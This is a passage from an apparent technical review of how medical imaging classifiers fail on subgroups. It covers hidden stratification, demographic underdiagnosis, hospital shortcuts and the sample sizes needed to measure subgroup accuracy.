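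DFR may lead on Waterbirds partly because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the validation set. If the benchmark retrained the last layer on those pictures, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, the layer could learn to ignore the background without group labels. A hospital's own validation data would rarely be balanced this way.

A method designed to help weak groups can also lower their accuracy. LfF, which tries to identify difficult examples without group labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 13.7% on CheXpert. Its average worst-group accuracy across all the datasets was 52.9%, 7 points below that of ordinary training.

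To find out why the gains were so uneven, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of either the features or the last layer. The table shows the average change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| What they balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

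This fits the explanation that the last layer weights features wrongly when there is a spurious correlation or a rare class. When an attribute is rare, the features themselves may be poor, in which case only better features can help, though a gain of 1.1 points is small. Balancing cannot help with an unseen attribute, because there are no pictures of it to balance. Pretraining on larger and more varied collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy on photographs.

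### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers use validation data to decide which training settings to keep and when to stop training. Without group labels, they cannot pick out the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured how many points lower worst-group accuracy is when developers use other rules to choose a model.

| Select the model with the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | Average of six datasets |
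|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| AUC | −12.2 | −10.4 | −8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy can be computed from the ordinary labels alone, but comes within 2 points of the ideal on average. On CheXpert, switching from overall accuracy to worst-class accuracy makes almost as much difference as switching from ordinary training to the best training method.

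The rule works when the classifier does poorly on a group because it does poorly on the group's whole class. It is less reliable when the group is a small part of its class. Only about 6% of the blond people in CelebA are men, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects accuracy on women. This may be why the rule loses 5 points on CelebA.

### The cost in false alarms

Yang and colleagues found that, on representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct.

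When a disease is rare, raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A classifier with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity raises 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so its precision is 57%. Another with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so its precision is 31%. If the two groups are the diseased and the healthy, the second classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 80%, compared with 60% for the first, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

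### How small the smallest groups are

The smallest group makes up 0.3% of the training X-rays in CheXpert and 0.2% (574 of 338,134) in CXRMultisite. If CheXpert's test set of 33,419 X-rays has the same mix as its training set, about 100 of them belong to the smallest group. A classifier that got all of these wrong instead of right would lose only 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. A test set of 1,000 X-rays with that mix would include about three from the group, too few to estimate the classifier's accuracy on it. These calculations are possible only because someone recorded the attribute that defines the group. The tables above would not show hidden stratification, in which a classifier fails on a subgroup that nobody has labelled.

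## Subgroup failures observed in medical data and clinics

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different, and a classifier can find one kind and miss another. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification and measured it in three collections of X-rays.

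### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). When a radiologist checked its test images, 80% of those with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, so most of these patients were already being treated.

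Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a copy of CheXNet, a network trained on this collection. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The drain is spuriously correlated with the diagnosis, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. The network does worse on the patients in most danger, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill while a treated one is usually harmless. In an emergency department, where most patients arrive without a drain, 0.77 is the better guide to performance.

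If every comparison used the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. That difference is much smaller than the 0.17 gap between the two groups.

The other two collections contain hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and limb X-rays from MURA, a public collection that labels each case only as normal or abnormal.

| Group | Share of positive cases | Result in the group | Overall result |
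|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% (38 cases) | Sensitivity 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Hip fractures classed as cervical | 13% (81 cases) | Sensitivity 91.1% | 98.1% |
| Hip fractures classed as subtrochanteric | 5% (29 cases) | Sensitivity 95.7% | 98.1% |
| Limb X-rays with metal hardware | 11% | AUC 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Limb X-rays with degenerative joint disease | 43% | AUC 0.76 | 0.91 |

Rarity alone does not explain these results. Metal hardware was the rarest of the labelled limb groups and the easiest to detect, while joint disease was the most common and the hardest. Joint disease has subtle signs, and only 60% of cases were marked abnormal in the original labels, compared with 92% of fractures, perhaps because radiologists tend to leave minor findings out of their reports. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients. The result for subtle hip fractures matters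 more, but it is based on about four missed fractures out of 38, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of 76% to 96%.

*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to close the performance gap between patients with and without chest drains. The system combines three networks. One classifies an image cropped to the lungs, another outlines the trapped air, and the third examines four patches where a small pneumothorax is most likely. A separate network detects the drains. The table compares AUCs on 1,962 X-rays.

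| Model | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| tCheXNet, another earlier model | 0.858 | 0.787 |
| Graf and colleagues, lung image only | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| Graf and colleagues, patches only | 0.946 | 0.878 |
| Graf and colleagues, all three networks | 0.960 | 0.948 |

The gap is therefore not inevitable, but the test is too small to show that it has gone, because only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraxes had no drain. By a standard approximation, the full system's difference of 0.012 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the true gap could be almost as large as tCheXNet's. Graf and colleagues also trained on 25,173 privately collected X-rays, so either the new data or the new design could explain the improvement.

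They then ran the system on 20,000 earlier examinations to look for pneumothoraces that the written reports had not mentioned. It flagged 62 patients without a drain, and a radiologist confirmed a pneumothorax in nine. Most of the 62 were false positives, but the nine belong to the group that CheXNet handled badly.

### Finding a group that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups:

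- **Schema completion:** Experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test set. This gives a clear score for every subtype on the list but cannot reveal one that the experts forgot.
- **Error auditing:** An expert looks through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed that many missed pneumothoraxes had no drain. The expert may overlook a rare group or one without an obvious visual sign.
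- **Algorithmic measurement:** Software sorts the test images into clusters, and experts examine those with high error rates. This saves labour but works only if the important groups are far apart in the numbers that the software compares.

The third method clustered the features that the network computes just before its final scores. Among pneumothorax images, chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, a difference an expert could easily have spotted. On the limb X-rays, the two clusters had similar shares of images with metal hardware (29% and 26%) and joint disease (12% and 8%), so the method failed to reveal either subgroup.

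A network's own features may leave out the very detail that causes its errors. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, therefore group X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. A Fourier transform gives the strength $|F(u,v)|$ of every wave pattern in the picture. They average it over a ring $\Omega(r)$ of patterns with the same frequency $r$:

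$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} |F(u,v)|$$

The method treats two X-rays as similar if their $P(r)$ values rise and fall together, as measured by correlation. Multiplying an image's brightness by a constant, without clipping, scales every $P(r)$ by the same factor and leaves the correlation unchanged. The method can therefore find groups that differ in sharpness or grain, but not groups that differ only by this kind of brightness scaling.

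Halimi and colleagues at the medical imaging company AZmed trained classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on three other datasets. They merged all clusters with fewer than ten X-rays into one group of outliers. Each cell below gives the AUC for the whole test set, then for the outliers.

| Finding | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 0.848, 0.776 | 0.765, 0.575 | 0.793, 0.772 |
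| Atelectasis | 0.888, 0.931 | 0.739, 0.530 | 0.778, 0.737 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.920, 0.956 | 0.787, 0.660 | 0.835, 0.645 |

AUC is lower for the outliers in seven of the nine comparisons and higher in two. If each direction were equally likely, AUC would be lower in seven or more comparisons 9% of the time. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals or the size of the outlier groups. With 50 X-rays, half of them showing disease, an AUC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.12, so chance alone could produce several of these differences.

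Halimi and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they divided the X-rays into two to ten clusters by frequency content and compared them with random groups of the same sizes and label mix. AUC consistently varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. Frequency content is therefore related to accuracy, but the experiment does not show whether the scanner, later processing or the patients' bodies explain this. On CheXpert itself, the network did about as well on the outliers as on the other clusters, perhaps because it had seen similar images in training.

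### Models that miss a whole diagnosis

Averages over several diseases can hide an even larger failure. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that take an image and a question and reply in words. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings in ChestX-ray14, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each finding. One model answered "no" to almost every question. The table gives the other four models' overall accuracy and their sensitivity for four of the findings.

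| | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Infiltration (hazy shadows) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pneumothoraxes, often with a fluent explanation of why the lungs looked normal. Their averages were already poor, since random answers would score 50%. Averages are more misleading when comparing the two better models, MedGemma and Lingshu. MedGemma has the highest average but is worse at detecting pneumothorax, even after counting false alarms (66% accuracy compared with 77%). It also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays that had none.

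Rewording the question did not solve the problem, and neither did using full-resolution images. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times as large found only 19 of the 432 cases. A lower threshold would not help much either. When Kale and Bajwa ranked the X-rays by how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", the AUCs were only 0.64 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.59 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Kale and Bajwa repeated the test on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, and both models again missed all 432 cases. They call the dataset independent, but Graf and colleagues, who also used SIIM-ACR outlines, describe the images as part of ChestX-ray14. The repeat test rules out wrong labels as the cause, but if Graf and colleagues are right, it does not test the models on images from a new hospital.

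Kale and Bajwa also trained a linear classifier on each model's internal representations. On SIIM-ACR it reached an AUC of 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL, so both models contain some information about pneumothorax that is not reflected in their answers. Some of this information may come from drains, since a radiologist's outline confirms the pneumothorax but does not rule out a visible drain in the X-ray. On the original ChestX-ray14 labels, removing the cases with a visible drain lowered the classifier's AUC for Lingshu from 0.79 to 0.60, although only 92 positive cases remained.

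### Differences by sex, age and ethnicity

Hospitals record some groups, such as men and women. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ChestX-ray14, using training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women. They used the same number of images of each disease for men and women, so different disease rates could not explain the results.

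Larrazabal and colleagues found that networks trained on one sex had lower AUCs on the other. When one sex made up a quarter of the training images, average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with equal numbers. A network trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as one trained on that sex alone. The pattern was the same with three network designs and on the CheXpert dataset. They repeated each experiment on 20 random splits of 48,568 images, but the splits overlap, so the p-values make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

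Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, kept the natural mix of patients instead. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR (371,858 images from 65,079 patients), CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and all three together. For each group $g$ they measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the network labels "no finding":

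$$P(\text{prediction is "no finding"} \mid \text{disease present},\, g)$$

In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It tended to be higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The test set had 36,421 images. If its patient mix matches that of the whole collection, about 5,000 of them come from patients recorded as Black, 1,700 from Hispanic patients and 800 from people under 20.

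Women supplied 48% of the images, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to explain the gap for them. The pattern also differed in ChestX-ray14, where men and people over 80 had the highest rates. That test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, and its images came from the NIH hospital, which admits patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also reports a large gap in a more recent model that combines images and text. In MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differ by around 20 percentage points. The two groups have 29,209 and 25,350 images, so chance cannot explain a difference of that size, but differences in illness between young and old women might.

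### Gaps from prevalence and from wrong labels

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' design cannot identify the cause of the gaps. The groups differ in age and in how often they are ill, and doctors may have mislabelled some groups more than others. In CheXpert, for example, 7% of white women over 40 are labelled "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40.

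A calculation shows how much a difference like this can matter. Suppose each X-ray gives evidence $x$ that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for healthy patients and −1 for ill ones. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups. If a share $p$ of a group is healthy, Bayes' theorem gives the log-odds that a patient from that group is healthy:

$$2x + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The classifier reports "no finding" when this is above zero, meaning that health is more likely than illness.

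| | 7% healthy | 21% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients labelled "no finding" | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Healthy patients labelled ill | 62% | 37% |
| "No finding" results that are wrong | 27% | 22% |

An ill patient in the second group is more than four times as likely as one in the first to receive a "no finding" result, even though all the labels are correct and the evidence is equally good in both groups. The example also reproduces two other patterns that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. Groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms, and a "no finding" result was more often correct for women and young people. The researchers saw the first pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, but a difference in prevalence alone can produce it.

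The example assumes that the network can infer the patient's group from the image. Otherwise, it would apply the same cutoff for $x$ to everyone, and both groups would have equal underdiagnosis rates. Even without this inference, a gap can arise if one group has more of the diseases that are hard to see.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose a group contains 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, and doctors have recorded 20 of the ill ones as healthy. A perfect classifier flags all 100 ill patients, but 20 are scored as false alarms. A classifier that copies the doctors' labels misses those 20 and gets a perfect score. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took their test labels from the same source as their training labels, so a fair model could score badly and an unfair one could go undetected. Software had also extracted these labels from written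 reports, and its F1 score against radiologists, which combines precision and sensitivity, was only 0.76 for "no finding" in CheXpert.

The remedy for a subgroup failure depends on its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but that experts must relabel the images if the labels are wrong. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that separate thresholds are hard to set for small groups, and that the number of thresholds multiplies with every additional attribute. They also argue that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients whatever its cause. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest that the models are fair.

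Kale and Bajwa gave every combination of sex and age group the same number of positive and negative X-rays for each finding, which avoided part of the problem. They found no significant gap by sex or age. This is consistent with Bernhardt and colleagues' argument, but the models were different and several performed near chance, which leaves little room for a gap between groups.

### Skin tone

Classifiers of skin photographs may also do worse on dark skin, because lesions can look different on it and training collections contain few pictures of it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pools earlier studies, reports an average AUC 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes an evaluation by Daneshjou and colleagues on varied photographs with laboratory-confirmed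 diagnoses. Performance was lower on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and further training on suitable images reduced the gap.

Laboratory confirmation removes one of Bernhardt and colleagues' objections, since the labels no longer depend on how a doctor judged the photograph. But the mix of diseases can still differ between skin tones. If the photographs of darker skin include more uncommon diseases, some of the apparent effect of skin tone comes from that difference. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* adds that Daneshjou and colleagues' collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, is small by the standards of radiology, and that researchers have questioned whether the Fitzpatrick scale, which was not designed as a general measure of skin tone, gives consistent results.

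Changes in the images and the diseases can lower accuracy by more than the average gap between skin tones. In a 2019 skin-lesion competition, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark and 58.8% on images chosen to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Algorithms had particular difficulty with diseases absent from their training data. In the pooled studies, AUCs were highest in specialist clinics and lowest with smartphones, where the camera and the patients are likely to differ from those in the clinics.

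### X-ray settings and race

Networks can recognise a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, and researchers have not fully explained how. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while networks that used chest X-rays scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index. For mammograms, breast density and age together scored 0.61, while networks that used the images scored 0.81.

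Part of the signal may come from how staff take and process the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites Lotter (2024), who reported that acquisition settings, such as the exposure and the direction of the X-ray beam, influence how networks recognise race in chest X-rays. Lotter also reported that reducing this influence reduces underdiagnosis bias.

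Settings like these can create a gap between groups even if the network gives identical images the same score. In the earlier example of a scanner that raised every score by 0.8, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 42%. Suppose 60% of group A's X-rays come from that scanner but only 20% of group B's. The false-positive rate is then about 32% in group A and 21% in group B. Within each scanner, the groups would have the same false-positive rate, and a separate threshold for each scanner would close the gap without recording patients' race.

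Islam and colleagues applied the same artificial brightness changes to every patient group, so a gap between groups could widen only if the same change affected them differently. In a hospital, the changes themselves may differ between groups, for example if one group arrives more often through the emergency department.

### Transfer between hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the models on X-rays from both sources and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

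| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single hospital did significantly worse on X-rays from the other training hospital than on those of new patients from its own. Neither did significantly worse on the Indiana X-rays, but only 39 of those 3,807 showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of the estimates.

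The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The combined AUC is misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. In almost three quarters of the pairs of ill and healthy patients used to calculate the combined AUC, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the images and scored every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached an AUC of 0.861.

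A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was the metal marker that staff place in the corner of an image to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 test X-rays by department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and one type stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a classifier for a single hospital could learn to use the scanner as a clue to pneumonia.

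To test whether prevalence causes this shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew five samples with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Every sample had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
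| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more unequal the two hospitals were, the higher the AUC was on new patients pooled from both, and the lower it was in Indiana. The first trend is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue, but the second is less certain because the Indiana values have wide confidence intervals. A developer who pools data from several hospitals should report the AUC within each of them, because the pooled AUC can rise while the network learns less about the disease.

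### Causes that change together

Zech and colleagues could set the prevalence in their samples, but the original hospitals differed in many other ways.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 47 | 63 | 50 |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 34.2% | 1.0% |
| Patients | Probably many outpatients | Mostly inpatients too ill to go to the X-ray department | All outpatients |
| Source of labels | Software that reads reports | Software that also counts possible pneumonia | People who read reports |

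When AUC is lower at one of these hospitals than at another, the equipment, patients, labels and prevalence all differ too. Prevalence alone does not change the AUC within one hospital, but it affects what a network learns and often varies with disease severity. Statistical adjustment can separate two causes only if the data include cases where one varies without the other. If every older patient was X-rayed on the new scanner and every younger patient on the old one, no analysis of those images could separate the effect of age from that of the scanner.

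To separate the causes, researchers have to hold some of them constant. They can resample patients to equalise prevalence, as Zech and colleagues did, or have the same radiologists label images from every hospital. The effect of equipment is harder to isolate. The cleanest test would image the same people on two machines, but a second X-ray exposes them to more radiation. Altering existing images avoids the extra radiation, but only imitates a new machine.

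Performance can also differ within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a network that detects COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which had supplied its training data, and 0.67 on the second, which had 5,893 patients. The sets covered overlapping periods, but the second ran 11 months longer, to January 2022. The patients, the disease and the way staff took X-rays could all have changed in that time, and the two AUCs alone do not show which of these changes, if any, expltains the difference.

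## What a small test set can and cannot reveal

Several of the subgroup results above come from very few patients, such as 38 with subtle hip fractures and 39 with a pneumothorax but no drain. A score from so few patients can be far from the classifier's true accuracy. We can use statistics to estimate how large the error is likely to be, and how many images a study needs to detect a drop in accuracy of a given size.

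### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is $p$, the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of similar images. Count each test image as 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one such count is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If the $n$ images are independent, their variances add, so the number of correct predictions has variance $np(1-p)$. Accuracy is this number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy, called its standard error, is therefore

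$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 100 test images has a standard error of 3 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, or between 84% and 96%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

In practice, researchers know only the measured accuracy $\hat p$. The simplest confidence interval puts $\hat p$ into the standard error formula and extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$. This fails badly in small samples. If a classifier gets 10 out of 10 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten images can't prove that the classifier is perfect.

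The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each possible value of $p$ would produce. It includes every $p$ that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured accuracy. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, derive limits equivalent to

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\,\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n+z^2}$$

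where $k$ is the number of correct predictions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 correct out of 100, the centre is (90 + 1.92)/103.84 = 0.885 and the second part is 0.060, so the interval runs from 83% to 94%. The table shows the interval for the same measured accuracy in test sets of different sizes.

| Correct predictions | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
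| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 9,000 of 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% |

If a classifier gets 10 out of 10 cases correct, the interval is 72% to 100%. In the invented test set of 200 patients from the first section, the classifier found 5 of the 10 diseased patients in group B, so the interval is 24% to 76%.

Very small groups can easily hide a failure. Suppose a classifier is only 60% accurate in a group that has five test images. The probability that it gets at least four of them right is

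$$5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.337$$

so it scores 80% or more about one time in three. With 50 images from the group, this would happen about 0.2% of the time.

Only patients who have the disease count toward sensitivity. The review *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of software that detects fractures on X-rays with an expected sensitivity of 90%. To measure this sensitivity to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers need $1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.05^2$ = 138.3 patients with a fracture. If 20% of patients have a fracture, the study has to include 692 patients in total.

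### Why some studies need dozens of images and others thousands

A 95% interval should contain the true value for 95% of test sets. Coverage is the share of test sets for which it actually does. André and colleagues measured coverage for 12 classification and 12 segmentation (outlining organs or tumours) tasks in medical imaging, using the outputs of 19 trained models for each task.

Nobody knows the true accuracy of a real model, so André and colleagues fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They drew thousands of artificial test sets (usually 10,000) of each size, computed an interval from each set, and counted how many intervals contained the true value.

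The study compared the Wilson interval and other formulas with the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws new test sets from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of these scores as the interval. The BCa version also tries to correct for bias and skew. The table shows typical coverage with ten images.

| Score | Method | Coverage |
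|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wilson | About 95% |
| Accuracy | Percentile bootstrap | 91% |
| Accuracy | BCa bootstrap | 88% |
| Average overlap in segmentation | Student's t | 92.5% |
| Average overlap in segmentation | Bootstrap methods | 88% to 89% |

For accuracy, the choice between Wilson and bootstrap intervals matters little with more than about 25 images. Even an interval with good coverage can be too wide to be useful. With ten images, the typical interval for a classification score was about 50 points wide.

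Some methods guarantee at least 95% coverage for any distribution, but their intervals are much wider. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives an interval of ±13.6 points for accuracy on 100 images. The Wilson interval for 90 correct out of 100 is less than half as wide.

Researchers typically needed about 50 images for segmentation and 250 for classification to get a confidence interval 10 points wide. Classification needs more images because each result is either right or wrong, while a segmentation gets a score between 0 and 1, and these scores are often close together. An interval that wide implies a standard deviation between images of 0.18 for the 50 segmentation images and 0.40 for the 250 classification images, which is what an accuracy of 80% produces.

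An interval 5 points wide typically required about 250 images for average overlap and 1,000 for balanced accuracy. With 1,000 images, the interval for AUC was still wider than 5 points. A quarter of the segmentation models needed fewer than 50 images because their scores varied little.

Rare classes are a large part of the problem in classification. One of the 12 classification test sets has 823 images of the digestive tract in six classes, but only two images in the smallest class. Balanced accuracy gives each class a weight of one sixth, so one error in that class lowers it by 8.3 points, while overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. A skin-lesion test set has 6,541 images, but only 117 belong to the rarer class. If a classifier gets 80% of those right, the margin of error for that class is about 7 points.

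Imbalance also makes the confidence intervals less reliable. André and colleagues looked at the cases where the percentile bootstrap had unusually poor coverage with 50 images. All of these cases for accuracy, and 18 of 23 for balanced accuracy, came from imbalanced test sets.

### How many images it takes to detect a loss

A study's statistical power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

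Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on images from an old scanner and 85% accurate on images of other patients from a new one. The two measured accuracies are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. With $n$ images from each scanner, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For significance at the 5% level, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. It will be that large 80% of the time if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors bigger. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

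$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For this example, $n$ is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025 = 682. The study needs about 680 images from each scanner, or 1,360 in all.

A subgroup comparison usually takes more. Suppose the classifier is 85% accurate in a group that makes up 10% of the test set and 90% accurate in everyone else. If the group has $n_g$ members, the rest of the test set has $9n_g$, so its variance is divided by nine:

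$$n_g = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.09/9)}{0.0025} = 431$$

The test set needs about 430 members of the group and therefore about 4,300 images. Adding majority patients would help very little, because even if researchers knew the majority's accuracy exactly, they would still need 400 members of the group. If the group made up only 0.3% of patients, like the smallest group in CheXpert's training data, researchers would need about 133,000 images to find that many.

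The next table shows the smallest loss of accuracy that can be detected with 80% power in a group of a given size. It assumes that accuracy in the majority is 90% and is known exactly. The figures for the smallest groups are rough.

| Members of the group in the test set | Smallest loss detected with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 25 | 27 points |
| 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
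| 1,000 | 3 points |

If a study finds no significant difference in a group of 50 patients, the classifier could still be 10 percentage points less accurate in that group.

### The same images before and after a corruption

Testing the effect of a corruption takes far fewer images, because researchers can compare each image with an altered copy of itself. Whatever makes an image easy or hard to classify is present in both versions, so it largely cancels out.

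Suppose a corruption turns 6% of predictions from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Accuracy again falls from 90% to 85%, but only 7% of the predictions have changed. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* explains that McNemar's test uses only the pairs that differ, which here are the images classified correctly either with or without the corruption, but not both. If the corruption had no overall effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to go in either direction.

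Let $b$ be the share of predictions that become wrong and $c$ the share that become right. The number of images needed for 80% power is then

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

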